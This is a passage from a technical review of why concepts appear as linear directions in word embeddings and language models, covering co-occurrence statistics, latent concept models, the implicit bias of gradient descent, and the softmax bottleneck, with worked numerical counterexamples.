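Here ν(χ) is the ratio that all gender pairs share. The n words give n equations in only d unknowns, so most of the noise averages out, as in a regression. Up to a constant, the relative error is multiplied by √(d/n), which is about 0.07 for 300 dimensions and the paper's vocabulary of 68,430 words.

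The derivation shows how parallel differences can survive noise and compression, but it assumes the ratio condition. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) also object to the assumption that word vectors are evenly spread. An even spread would give the PMI table d equally strong components, but the strengths measured on Wikipedia vary widely. The noise argument can tolerate some variation, since it only needs the weakest component not to be far below the average.

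Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, avoid assumptions about how the vectors spread. They say that two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around both. They then derive

v_queen = v_king − v_man + v_woman + error

One part of the error measures how well "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "woman" and "king" together. The rest measures the statistical dependence between the words in each pair, and it cancels if both pairs are similarly dependent. The equation holds for any four words, so it explains an analogy only when the error is small. But *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) found that the paraphrases required for this explanation do not hold in practice. If so, the error must be small for some other reason, for instance because compression into a few hundred dimensions removes most of it.

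### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues go a step further back and derive the ratio condition from an assumption about meaning. Each word is a list of d attributes, such as male or female and royal or not, with values +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the word's surroundings independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, two words i and j appear together more or less often than chance by the factor

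M(i, j) = Π (1 + s_k α_i^k α_j^k)

Here α_i^k is the value of attribute k for word i, and s_k, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's strength. If gender has strength 0.5, the rate is multiplied by 1.5 when two words have the same gender and by 0.5 when they have different genders. The rate for "he" is therefore three times as high with "king" as with "queen", and three times as high with "man" as with "woman".

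Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

PMI(i, j) = δ + Σ γ_k α_i^k α_j^k, with γ_k = ½ log [(1 + s_k) / (1 − s_k)]

Apart from the constant δ, this is the dot product of two vectors whose entries are √γ_k α^k. Each attribute needs only one entry. Changing a word's gender changes the gender entry by a fixed amount, so analogies hold exactly. Without the logarithm, multiplying out the product creates terms for combinations such as "royal and female". Vectors with enough dimensions to capture these terms lose the parallel differences. With Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words, vectors built from the logarithms also solved more of the standard analogies than vectors built from M.

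Analogies also still worked very well when Korchinski and colleagues added noise and kept only a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 words possible with 12 attributes, provided the word vectors had at least 12 entries.

It also explains why "king" minus "queen" still matches "man" minus "woman" when the data excludes every co-occurrence of the two words in a pair. A word's vector depends on how often it appears with every word in the vocabulary, and the deletion changes only one of those numbers. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia text that removing these co-occurrences barely reduced accuracy on analogies.

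Korchinski and colleagues computed the vectors directly from the table of counts, without training a neural network. This is good evidence that compressed text statistics can produce parallel differences on their own. But the counts record which words appear near each other, while a language model predicts a token from everything before it. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out ambiguous words such as "bank" and attributes that form hierarchies.

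### A latent model of next-token prediction

Jiang and colleagues apply a similar idea to next-token prediction. Their model has three parts.

The first is a set of m binary latent variables C₁, …, C_m, called concepts. A concept vector c lists their values. If the concepts are human, royal and male, for example, (1, 1, 0) means human and royal but not male. The concepts may depend on each other, and their joint distribution is a Markov random field. This means that a graph links the concepts that depend on each other directly, and each concept is independent of the rest once the values of its neighbours are known.

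The second part maps each concept vector to its own token, so the token determines the concepts. If (1, 1, 0) is "king", then (1, 1, 1) is "queen".

The third part connects texts to concepts. A text is compatible with some concept vectors and rules out the rest. If all the compatible vectors agree on a concept, the text fixes that concept, and otherwise it leaves it open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes human and royal but leaves gender open, so its context is d = (1, 1, ?). The next token depends on the text only through the concepts that the text fixes:

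p(y | x) = p(c | the concepts fixed by x)

Three concepts give 8 tokens and 27 contexts. The language model assigns a context vector f(d) to each context and a token vector g(c) to each token, and it predicts with softmax. The theory assumes nothing else about the model's architecture.

### Theorem 3 and its proof

Choose one concept, C_i. For any concept vector c, let c⁰ and c¹ be the same vector with C_i set to 0 and to 1, and let Δ_c = g(c⁰) − g(c¹). For gender, these differences include "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman". The theorem assumes that, for every c and every context d that leaves C_i open, the model's probabilities satisfy

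log [p(c⁰ | d) / p(c¹ | d)] = log [P(C_i = 0) / P(C_i = 1)]

This assumption means that information in the context about other concepts does not change the odds of this one. Jiang and colleagues motivate it with the case where all concepts are independent. Let S be the space spanned by the vectors of contexts that do not determine C_i. By the theorem, the projections of all the Δ_c onto S are parallel. The proof has four steps.

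1. Let κ be the right side of the assumption. By the softmax identity, the left side is f(d)·Δ_c. So f(d)·Δ_c = κ for every c and every open context d.
2. Choose perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, u_k that span S. Each is a weighted sum of open context vectors, u_j = Σ_d a_jd f(d), and the weights a_jd do not depend on c.
3. Projecting Δ_c onto S does not change its dot product with any vector in S. The projection's dot product with u_j is therefore Σ_d a_jd f(d)·Δ_c = κ Σ_d a_jd.
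4. These dot products are the coordinates of the projection, which must equal κ Σ_j (Σ_d a_jd) u_j. Since c does not appear in this expression, the projection is the same for every c.

The projections are therefore not only parallel but identical.

### Testing the theorem

Let C be gender, with 1 for female, and suppose P(C = 1) = 0.4. Then κ = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. In every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" are κ, as are those of "man" over "woman". The vector that the pairs share plays the same role as the entry that was always 1 in the earlier example. It stores how common the two genders are and does not respond to evidence about gender.

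If P(C = 1) = 0.5, then κ = 0 and all the projections are zero. Zero vectors count as parallel, but they have no direction, so the theorem does not determine which direction represents gender.

Only contexts that state gender carry information about it, and the projection discards whatever is specific to those contexts. Jiang and colleagues exclude them because they give one member of a pair a probability of zero, which has no logarithm.

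The assumption also covers cases where the text does not determine the ratio. Suppose a context fixes "royal" and leaves gender open. It rules out both "man" and "woman", so the true ratio of their probabilities is 0/0. A softmax model still gives both words small positive probabilities because, as Marconato and colleagues note, softmax can never output zero. Their ratio could be anything. The theorem assumes it is 1.5, but this does not follow from the independence of the concepts.

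A small model shows how much freedom this leaves. Let gender and royalty be independent and evenly split, and give the tokens these vectors:

- man (5, 0, −5)
- woman (−5, 0, −5)
- king (0, 5, 5)
- queen (0, −5, 5)

| The context states | Context vector | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| royal | (0, 0, 2) | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| male | (1, 1, 0) | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
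| male and royal | (1, 2, 2) | −5 | −15 | 20 | 0 |
| female and royal | (−1, −1, 2) | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 |

The last four columns are scores. The four remaining contexts can have the vectors (0, 0, −2) for not royal, (−1, −1, 0) for female, (1, 1, −2) for male and not royal, and (−1, −1, −2) for female and not royal. The model then gives every token the right probability to within 0.0001 in all nine contexts, and longer vectors would make the errors arbitrarily small. The model also meets the diversity condition. Yet "man" minus "woman" is (10, 0, 0) and "king" minus "queen" is (0, 10, 0), so the two gender differences are at right angles.

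This is consistent with the proportional log-odds criterion, because the log-odds are not proportional. The log-odds of "king" over "queen" after "male and royal" are 20, but those of "man" over "woman" are only 10. The mismatch barely increases the model's loss, because neither "man" nor "woman" ever follows such a context.

The same thing can happen when P(C = 1) = 0.4. Suppose we add a fourth entry that is 1 in every context vector, 0.405 in the vectors for "man" and "king", and 0 in those for "woman" and "queen". The assumption of Theorem 3 now holds exactly, and both projections are (0, 0, 0, 0.405), but the cosine between the full differences is about 0.002. In this latent model, even independent concepts and a nearly perfect fit do not guarantee that a concept is represented by a single direction.

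### Concepts that depend on each other

Theorem 10 extends the result to dependent concepts. It considers only contexts that leave C_i open and fix all its neighbours in the graph, and it assumes that the model's log-odds for C_i match the true log-odds given the neighbours' values. The constant κ becomes a set of constants κ_σ, one for each combination σ of those values. Repeating the proof gives

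projection of Δ_c = Σ_σ κ_σ v_σ

where v_σ collects the terms from contexts in which the neighbours have the values σ. A concept with n neighbours has 2ⁿ such combinations, so the projected differences lie in a subspace of dimension at most 2ⁿ. Jiang and colleagues connect this with experiments in which truthfulness seemed to occupy several directions. The bound grows quickly. With 12 neighbours it reaches 4,096, which is the full width of the LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues tested.

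As stated, however, the assumption implies the much stronger result that the projections are again identical and lie on a single line, because neither κ_σ nor v_σ depends on c. This happens because the assumption also covers cases where the odds are 0/0. If gender depends on royalty, the assumption requires that, after a context that fixes "royal", the odds of "man" over "woman" equal those of "king" over "queen". But neither "man" nor "woman" can follow such a context, so their odds are undefined in the text.

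### Right angles between concepts

Theorem 7 assumes that C_i and C_j are separated in the graph, that every concept vector has a positive probability, and that the model matches the true probabilities wherever a context is compatible with a token. Suppose a context leaves C_i open and is compatible with c. Adding C_j's value in c to the context then changes the context vector in a direction orthogonal to the token difference for C_i. For example, "queen" minus "king" is orthogonal to f(royal) − f(nothing stated).

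When a token's concepts are compatible with a context, p(c | d) = p(c) / p(d), so the odds of "queen" over "king" are p(queen) / p(king) in every context compatible with both. Adding a statement that the word is royal does not change these odds. The context vectors with and without that statement therefore have the same dot product with "queen" minus "king", so their difference is orthogonal to "queen" minus "king".

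This argument works just as well for concepts that aren't separated, including those that strongly depend on each other. That fits the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, in which concepts were nearly orthogonal whether or not they were separated.

By Corollary 8, the token differences for C_i and C_j are orthogonal if both concepts have "matched representations", meaning that each has the same direction in the context vectors as in the token vectors. Applying Theorem 7 to a word with C_j = 0 and to one with C_j = 1, and subtracting, shows that the token difference for C_i is orthogonal to f(d with C_j = 1) − f(d with C_j = 0). Because the representations match, it is also orthogonal to the token difference for C_j.

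The corollary would explain why Park and colleagues found most separable concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product in LLaMA-2. But text statistics cannot guarantee matched representations, because an invertible matrix can change the angle between a context direction and a token direction without changing any probability. The match is also weak in LLaMA-2. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and compared the difference between their representations with the token difference for those words. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching pairs.

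The argument behind Theorem 7 also shows that the latent model is limited, because its odds of "queen" over "king" can only equal the base rate p(queen) / p(king), indicate certainty in one direction or the other, or be undefined. Real texts often give partial evidence. For example, "The monarch adjusted the tiara and turned to the" makes a female word more likely but not certain. The proportional log-odds criterion is mainly about how such evidence affects different pairs, and the latent model has no contexts that provide it.

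### How realistic the assumptions are

Full independence is a strong requirement. It implies that queens are as common relative to kings as women are relative to men and actresses relative to actors. An entry that is always 1 can account for differences in these base rates, but only if each context shifts the odds of all the pairs by the same factor. Some concepts cannot be independent. If "mammal" and "animal" are both binary concepts, the combination "mammal but not animal" has a probability of zero. This also violates Theorem 7's assumption that every concept vector can occur.

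Giving every concept vector its own token is even less realistic. LLaMA-2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens can cover all combinations of 14 binary concepts, but not of 15. The 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested would need about 134 million tokens. Ambiguous tokens also break the rule that each token determines its concepts.

Missing words may not prevent concepts from being linear, since the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues still worked with most of its vocabulary removed. But they removed words at random, and the gaps in real vocabularies are systematic. Whole classes of words, such as those for furniture, have no male and female versions. Jiang and colleagues trained small models with missing combinations and found that token differences stayed largely parallel.

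Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that requiring log-odds to match in every context is stringent. In their simulations, concepts became almost perfectly linear even when the dependencies between them were random, which violates the assumption of Theorem 3. They concluded that something besides the text was contributing to the linearity, and examined gradient descent as a possible cause.

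## The view that gradient descent makes concepts linear

Jiang and colleagues looked beyond text statistics because of results from small simulations. They drew a random graph of dependencies among three to seven binary concepts, picked conditional probabilities at random between 0.3 and 0.7, and sampled lists of concept values. They then hid some values in each list and trained a model to predict the full list from the rest, so a hidden value stood for a concept that the text leaves open. Random dependencies break the assumption of Theorem 3, but the token differences for a given concept still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

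Accurate predictions alone would not guarantee this, even in a model with no more dimensions than concepts. Suppose gender and royalty are independent and evenly split, and a two-dimensional model puts "man" at (−20, −10), "woman" at (20, −10), "king" at (−10, 10) and "queen" at (10, 10). If the context vector for "male" is (−2, 1), "man" and "king" both score 30 and the other two words score −10 or less. Suitable vectors exist for the other eight contexts too, so the model can predict almost perfectly. But "king" minus "man" is (10, 20) and "queen" minus "woman" is (−10, 20), which have a cosine of only 0.6.

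Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours the linear solutions over ones like this. Their explanation starts with the contexts that state the concept, which Theorem 3 leaves out.

### Probabilities of zero

In the latent model, "king" has zero probability after a text that fixes the next word as female. Softmax cannot output zero, so the language model can always lower its loss further by widening the gap between the scores of "queen" and "king".

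Let f₁ be the context vector when the text states only "female", f₀ the context vector when it states only "male", and δ the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". By the log-odds identity,

p(king | female) / p(queen | female) = exp(−f₁·δ)

p(queen | male) / p(king | male) = exp(f₀·δ)

Both ratios should be zero. Jiang and colleagues add them together and treat the sum as a loss:

L(δ) = exp(−f₁·δ) + exp(f₀·δ)

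This is a classification problem with two data points, the context vectors f₁ and f₀. The weight vector δ should give f₁ a positive score and f₀ a negative one. No δ minimizes the loss, because doubling any δ that classifies both points correctly makes both terms smaller. Gradient descent therefore keeps making δ longer, and the question is which direction it points in.

### The maximum-margin theorem

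Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this question for any number of data points. Let x₁, …, x_N be the points, with the signs of the negative examples flipped so that a correct classifier w has w·x_n > 0 for every n. The data are separable if such a w exists. For losses that fall off exponentially, and a small enough step size, gradient descent then behaves as

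w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where t counts the steps and ŵ is the shortest vector that satisfies ŵ·x_n ≥ 1 for every n. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and in any case grows much more slowly than log t. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning that its dividing line is as far as possible from the nearest data points. The starting point has no effect on the final direction.

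This happens because each point x_n adds a multiple of itself to w at every step, in proportion to exp(−w·x_n). As w grows, the points with the lowest scores w·x_n outweigh all the others, so in the long run w is a positive combination of those points alone. Among the vectors that satisfy the constraints, only the shortest has this property. The growth is logarithmic because, when w is about ŵ log t, the lowest-scoring points have exp(−w·x_n) of about 1/t, and steps of size 1/t add up to about log t.

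The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen as 1/t, but the error in the direction has typically fallen only as 1/log t, so halving that error means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the weight vector in late training as growing longer while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues saw similar growth in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the length of its weight vector only doubled.

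### Why all the pairs end up parallel

Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues applies this result to a single concept. The loss is the two-term loss above, summed over all the counterfactual pairs for that concept. The context vectors f₁ and f₀ stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the token vectors. As training continues indefinitely, the cosine between any two of the pair differences approaches 1.

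The proof takes three steps.

1. Write δ_c for the difference of pair c. Each δ_c appears in only two terms of the loss, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each pair.
2. These problems are identical, because every pair has to separate the same two points, f₁ and f₀.
3. By the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, each δ_c turns towards the maximum-margin vector for those points. There is only one such vector, so all the differences end up pointing the same way.

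Suppose f₁ = (2, 1) and f₀ = (−1, 1). For δ = (a, b), the constraints are 2a + b ≥ 1 and a − b ≥ 1. The shortest vector satisfies both with equality, which gives δ = (2/3, −1/3). The differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both turn towards the direction of δ, whatever their initial values.

The difference between the two context vectors is (3, 0), and its cosine with (2/3, −1/3) is about 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. So under Theorem 4, a concept can be linear in the token vectors without having the same direction in the context vectors.

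The theorem as stated requires only that f₁ and f₀ differ, which is not quite enough. If one is a positive multiple of the other, no vector can give them scores of opposite sign, so the data are not separable. Take f₁ = (2, 1) and f₀ = (4, 2). The loss then depends only on the score f₁·δ and reaches its minimum when that score is about −0.23. Gradient descent stops there, and each δ_c keeps its initial component perpendicular to (2, 1), so the differences need not become parallel. An extra assumption easily fixes this, since two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost never exact multiples of each other.

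The need for infinite training time is harder to dismiss. Each step changes δ_c by a combination of f₁ and f₀, so the part of δ_c perpendicular to the plane of these two vectors never changes. The differences become parallel only because the part in the plane eventually outgrows the perpendicular part. Suppose two differences start at right angles to each other and to the plane, each with length 5, and gradient descent acts on them directly in small steps. With the context vectors from the example, the cosine between them reaches about 0.59 at t = 1,000, 0.83 at a million and 0.95 at a trillion, where t is now the number of steps times the step size.

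A penalty on the length of the vectors, common in practice, would make all the differences δ_c identical at a finite length, because each would minimise the same strictly convex function, which has a single minimum. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that this minimum also approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty shrinks to zero. However, the differences would then be identical partly because of the penalty, not only because of an implicit bias of gradient descent.

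### Training both sides together

In a real model, the context vectors also change during training. Jiang and colleagues first show that in an accurate model, the token difference and the context difference for a concept must have a large dot product. If "queen" has a probability of 0.5 after "female", "king" has the same probability after "male", and all the model's probabilities are within 0.01 of the truth, then δ·(f₁ − f₀) is at least 7.8. But two vectors can have a large dot product because they are long, even if the angle between them is wide.

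Theorem 12 concerns the angle. It considers two vectors, u and v, and the loss L = exp(−u·v). With step size η, gradient descent updates them by

u ← u + ηLv and v ← v + ηLu

Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

u + v ← (1 + ηL)(u + v) and u − v ← (1 − ηL)(u − v)

The sum keeps its direction and grows, while the difference shrinks. The loss falls to zero only if the sum grows without limit, and as long as the loss stays above any positive level, the sum grows by at least a fixed factor at each step. So the sum does grow without limit, and u and v both end up pointing along it. The one exception is a start with u = −v, where the sum is zero. (The published proof takes a longer route and also shows that the cosine rises at every step.)

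How soon the vectors align depends on their initial lengths. Suppose they start at right angles with equal lengths and the steps are small. By the time the loss has fallen to 0.001, their cosine is 0.99 if they started with length 1, but only 0.27 if they started with length 5.

Theorem 5 combines the two results. It takes the loss of Theorem 4, lets gradient descent train the context vectors too, and assumes that f₁, f₀ and all the token differences start at right angles to one another with the same length. In the limit, the token differences are parallel to each other and also to f₁ − f₀. The proof relies on symmetry. With this start, all the terms of the loss have the same value q at any given step. If V is the sum of the K token differences and D is f₁ − f₀, the updates are

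V ← V + KηqD and D ← D + 2ηqV

Rescaling V by √2 and D by √K gives the updates of Theorem 12, so V and D align. Each token difference equals its starting value plus a vector shared by all of them. This shared vector grows without limit, so the individual differences also align.

Theorem 5 would therefore remove the 27-degree gap that fixed context vectors left in the example. It would also supply the matched representations that Corollary 8 requires for different concepts to be orthogonal, which text statistics could not guarantee.

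Jiang and colleagues suggest that the condition on the starting vectors is unnecessary, since their simulations didn't impose it. They add that random vectors with many dimensions meet it approximately. This is reasonable, but the proof uses exact symmetry at every step, so it doesn't cover vectors that meet the condition only approximately.

### What the simulations found

The simulated models used softmax, cross-entropy and all the contexts at once, so they fall well outside the conditions of the theorems. Jiang and colleagues trained them by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples (here, 100). They then repeated the experiment with Adam, which rescales the step for each coordinate according to recent gradients. The table gives the average cosines among the token differences for a concept, among its context differences, and between the two kinds.

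| Concepts | Token | Context | Between | Token, Adam | Context, Adam | Between, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.959 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |

The cosines rose quickly as the loss fell, so the models did not need anything close to infinite training time. These results are the best evidence for the view, because the "between" columns measure an angle that the predictions do not determine. Something other than the text must therefore have produced a value of 0.98.

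Jiang and colleagues ran two further tests with less complete data. The first used ten concepts but included at most 50 or 100 of the 1,024 possible choices of which concepts to hide. The average cosine was still 0.96 to 0.97 for token differences and 0.92 to 0.95 for context differences.

The second test also removed some combinations of concepts, as if the vocabulary had no word for them. Here the context side did much worse. With ten concepts, the average cosine was 0.95 for token differences and 0.78 for context differences. With twelve, it was 0.90 and 0.55, and the cosine between token and context differences was 0.70. Jiang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The larger models may have needed more training, since the number of vectors grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Or the missing combinations, which have zero probability in every context, may have made the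 vectors less aligned. The second possibility would be more serious for the theory, because real vocabularies lack words for most combinations of concepts.

The simulations also do not show how much of the linearity comes from gradient descent. The models had only as many dimensions as concepts, which left little room for non-linear solutions. Jiang and colleagues found that the cosines fell only slightly with fewer dimensions, but they did not report results for wider models. They also used only gradient-based methods and did not compare these models with ones that reached the same loss in another way.

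### Alignment in LLaMA-2

Theorem 5 predicts that a concept's direction in the context vectors matches its direction in the token vectors. Jiang and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2 with translated passages from a collection of books in two languages. For each passage, they computed the difference between the two versions' context vectors, then averaged these differences. They compared this average with the average token difference for each of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues used.

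For French and Spanish passages, the closest of the 27 concepts was French-to-Spanish, followed by the other three language concepts and then various verb forms. French–German, English–French and German–Spanish passages gave similar results, with high values for the matching concept and related language concepts. However, none of the cosines was close to 1. In the charts by Jiang and colleagues, the bars reach about 0.35 for French–Spanish and only about 0.16 for English–French. The charts also plot absolute values, so they don't show whether the two differences pointed in the same direction or in opposite directions.

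The second test used the sentence pairs mentioned earlier, which were Winograd schemas such as "The table won't fit through the doorway because it is too wide" and the same sentence with "narrow" instead of "wide". The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones, and the highest values were 0.161 and 0.081 respectively.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the Winograd sentences with the 27 concepts. The wide–narrow pair had a cosine of 0.309 with the small-to-big concept, and a short–tall pair had 0.303. The highest value, 0.311, was between male-to-female and a pair of sentences ending in "charming woman" and "charming baby". Jiang and colleagues consider this match reasonable because all four words describe attributes of a person, but the sentences differ in age, not gender. These are the three highest results, and comparing so many pairs should produce some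 high values.

A weaker explanation could also account for the partial alignment that Jiang and colleagues say "already serves to strongly validate" their theory. Their own bound implies that any accurate model must give a concept's token difference and context difference a large positive dot product, while the dot products for unrelated concepts can be small. Matching pairs would then tend to have higher cosines than non-matching ones, however the model was trained. Only cosines near 1 would be distinctive evidence for Theorem 5, and LLaMA-2's are not near 1. Jiang and colleagues reply that natural language is more complex than their simulations and that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension. Either could be true, but the low cosines still wouldn't be evidence for the theorem.

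### Several concepts at once

Theorems 4 and 5 involve only two contexts, one that states "female" and one that states "male". Most texts state many things at once, and Jiang and colleagues show that this can change the result, using an example with three concepts. Let the concepts be royalty, gender and number (singular or plural).

If every training context specifies royalty alone, the token vectors form two clusters, one for royal words and one for the rest. If every context specifies both royalty and gender, they form four. "Queen" minus "king" is then parallel to "queens" minus "kings", but not to "woman" minus "man". Jiang and colleagues call the two concepts coupled because the direction for gender depends on whether the word is royal. The coupling disappears when the model learns from all the contexts, including those that specify gender alone.

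The coupling has a geometric explanation. Training pushes the four clusters apart, and if they end up equally far from each other, they form a regular tetrahedron. Opposite edges of a regular tetrahedron are perpendicular, so the gender difference for royal words would be at right angles to the one for other words. A context that states only gender changes this, because a single context vector must separate all the female words from all the male ones. That gives every gender difference a component in the same direction.

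The theory therefore depends on how often real texts state one concept and leave the others open. Jiang and colleagues reply that a complete set of contexts isn't necessary, and their ten-concept simulations support this. But the simulations hid concepts at random, so many contexts left several concepts open.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the opposite extreme, where every context has exactly one possible next token. They argue that most of the training data for modern models is like this, because a long passage almost never occurs twice. For this case, theory predicts "neural collapse", in which contexts with the same next token share one vector and these vectors are all equally far apart, so the distances between them don't reflect similarities in meaning.

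In one of their experiments, small transformers learned to name coloured shapes. Each input contained an identifying number, a shade such as "dark red" and a specific shape such as "small circle". The correct output was a single token for the basic colour and shape, such as "red circle". There were two colours, four shapes and 800 inputs. The researchers compared the similarities between context vectors with two ideal patterns, one based on shared colours and shapes and the other on neural collapse. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar vectors, although nothing in the outputs linked "red circle" to "red square". Later, the similarities matched this pattern less and the neural collapse pattern more, especially in larger models.

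In a fully collapsed model, "red circle" minus "blue circle" is perpendicular to "red square" minus "blue square", so the cosine for colour is 0, whereas in Theorem 5 it tends to 1. Both values are limits of gradient descent on a softmax loss or part of one, and they differ because the contexts differ. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the linear structure was a feature of early training, so a proof about infinite time could not have explained it. They also found that the collapse was generally strongest near the output, and earlier layers could keep more of the shared structure.

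### From the simplified loss to real training

The loss in Theorems 4 and 5 leaves out most of what a language model learns, including how often each token occurs. Jiang and colleagues defend it in two ways. First, softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so it makes sense to study differences between token vectors. Second, ratios close to zero require very large gaps between scores, so these ratios should dominate the directions of those vector differences.

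*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) supports the second argument with a theorem about the full loss. Thrampoulidis keeps the context vectors fixed and trains the token vectors on real counts of which tokens follow each context. For example, "doctor", "lawyer" and "mother" may each sometimes follow "She is excellent at her role as a", while "run" never does. Under certain conditions, gradient descent finds token vectors with two parts. One part converges to finite values and reproduces the log-odds between the tokens that do appear. The other grows without limit in a maximum-margin direction, which depends on which tokens never appear after which contexts, not on how often the other tokens appear.

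Together with a symmetry argument, this extends Theorem 4 to the full softmax loss. In an example with the words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", the context vectors are fixed at (2, 1) for "female" and (−1, 1) for "male". "Woman" and "queen" can follow the female context, and "man" and "king" can follow the male one. Swapping "woman" with "queen" leaves the margin problem unchanged, and its solution is unique, so the growing parts of their vectors must be equal. The same holds for "man" and "king". The differences "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" therefore grow in the same direction, (2/3, −1/3), however common each word is.

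The conditions are demanding, though. Thrampoulidis shows that they hold when the context vectors are linearly independent and the model has more dimensions than there are distinct contexts, but LLaMA-2's training data contains vastly more contexts than LLaMA-2 has dimensions. He notes that a more complex output layer could reduce the number of dimensions needed. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to trained context vectors and reports that the vectors of contexts followed by similar sets of words increasingly align during training, whatever the frequencies of those words.

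#### Exact zeros and small probabilities

In real text, few words are impossible. "King" can follow a passage about a woman, for instance if she is about to meet one. Training data contain many zero counts, because most tokens never appear after any given passage, but these zeros carry less information about concepts. If a passage occurs once and is followed by "queen", "king" has a count of zero, but so do "woman", "chair" and nearly everything else.

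In this example, the differences remain nearly parallel if small probabilities replace the zeros. Suppose the odds of "queen" over "king" are 1,000 to 1 after "female" and 1 to 1,000 after "male", while the odds of "woman" over "man" are 100 to 1 and 1 to 1,000 in the same contexts. With the context vectors from the example, the two differences that reproduce these odds are (4.6, −2.3) and (3.8, −3.1), and their cosine is 0.98. They are nearly parallel because both pairs have heavily one-sided odds in each context. But now the finite odds, which come from text statistics, determine the differences within the plane, and gradient descent only ensures that nothing is added outside it.

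#### Other optimisers

Jiang and colleagues proved their theorems for ordinary gradient descent. They argue that the stochastic version behaves much the same if the steps are small, and Soudry and colleagues observed the same limiting direction in an experiment with it. But Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam did not reach the usual maximum-margin solution on a simple dataset. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a different maximum-margin solution, which limits the largest entry of the weight vector instead of its length. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam uses one example at a time, it approaches the same solution as gradient descent on some datasets.

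This matters less for parallel token differences than for matched representations. In Theorem 4, every pair has to separate the same two points, so any method with a single limiting direction would make the differences parallel. But that direction can depend on the method. If f₁ = (2, 1) and f₀ = (−2, −1), gradient descent turns every difference towards (2, 1), the same direction as f₁ − f₀. Limiting the largest entry instead gives (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with f₁ − f₀. The theorems about Adam, like Theorem 4, keep the data points fixed, so they don't show what happens when Adam trains both sides together. The simulations suggest that the sides still align, at least in small models.

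#### Lookup tables and transformers

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is not specific to any architecture. In their theorems and simulations, however, every context has its own vector, which gradient descent can move without affecting any other. Language models do store token vectors this way, in a table with one row per token. But a transformer computes all its context vectors with the same weights, so a change that moves the vector for one text also moves the vectors for many others. Soudry and colleagues extended their theorem to networks with several layers only in special cases, such as when gradient descent trains a single layer and the rest stay fixed.

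## The view that limited width selects which concepts become linear

The small models that Jiang and colleagues trained had as many dimensions as concepts, so every concept could have its own direction. Real models have less room. LLaMA-2, for example, has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions. Its scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Each score is the dot product of two vectors with d entries, so the table has rank at most d, meaning that every column is a weighted sum of at most d of the columns. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) reports that the table remains low-dimensional when it covers longer continuations instead of single tokens. The bottleneck alone does not explain that, which suggests that the predictions themselves have a simple structure.

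On this view, training compresses a very large table that pairs contexts with next words into a few dimensions. The strongest patterns in the table become directions in the vector space, and the weaker ones appear late in training or not at all.

### Reading a concept off a table

Take four words and four contexts. Write 1 where the word can follow the context and 0 where it cannot, then subtract each column's average:

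| | He is a | She is a | Her brother is a | The ruler is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| woman | −½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| king | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| queen | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any table as a sum of patterns of the form σuvᵀ. The vector u has one entry per word and v has one entry per context. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal to the corresponding vectors of every other pattern. The number σ, the singular value, is the pattern's strength. This table has two patterns:

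- σ = 1.73, u = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), v = (1, −1, 1, 0)/√3
- σ = 1, u = ½(−1, −1, 1, 1), v = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The first pattern is gender, because the signs in the first u separate "man" and "king" from "woman" and "queen". "The ruler is a" has a zero in v because it gives no information about gender. The second pattern is royalty. Gender is stronger because three contexts depend on it and only one depends on royalty.

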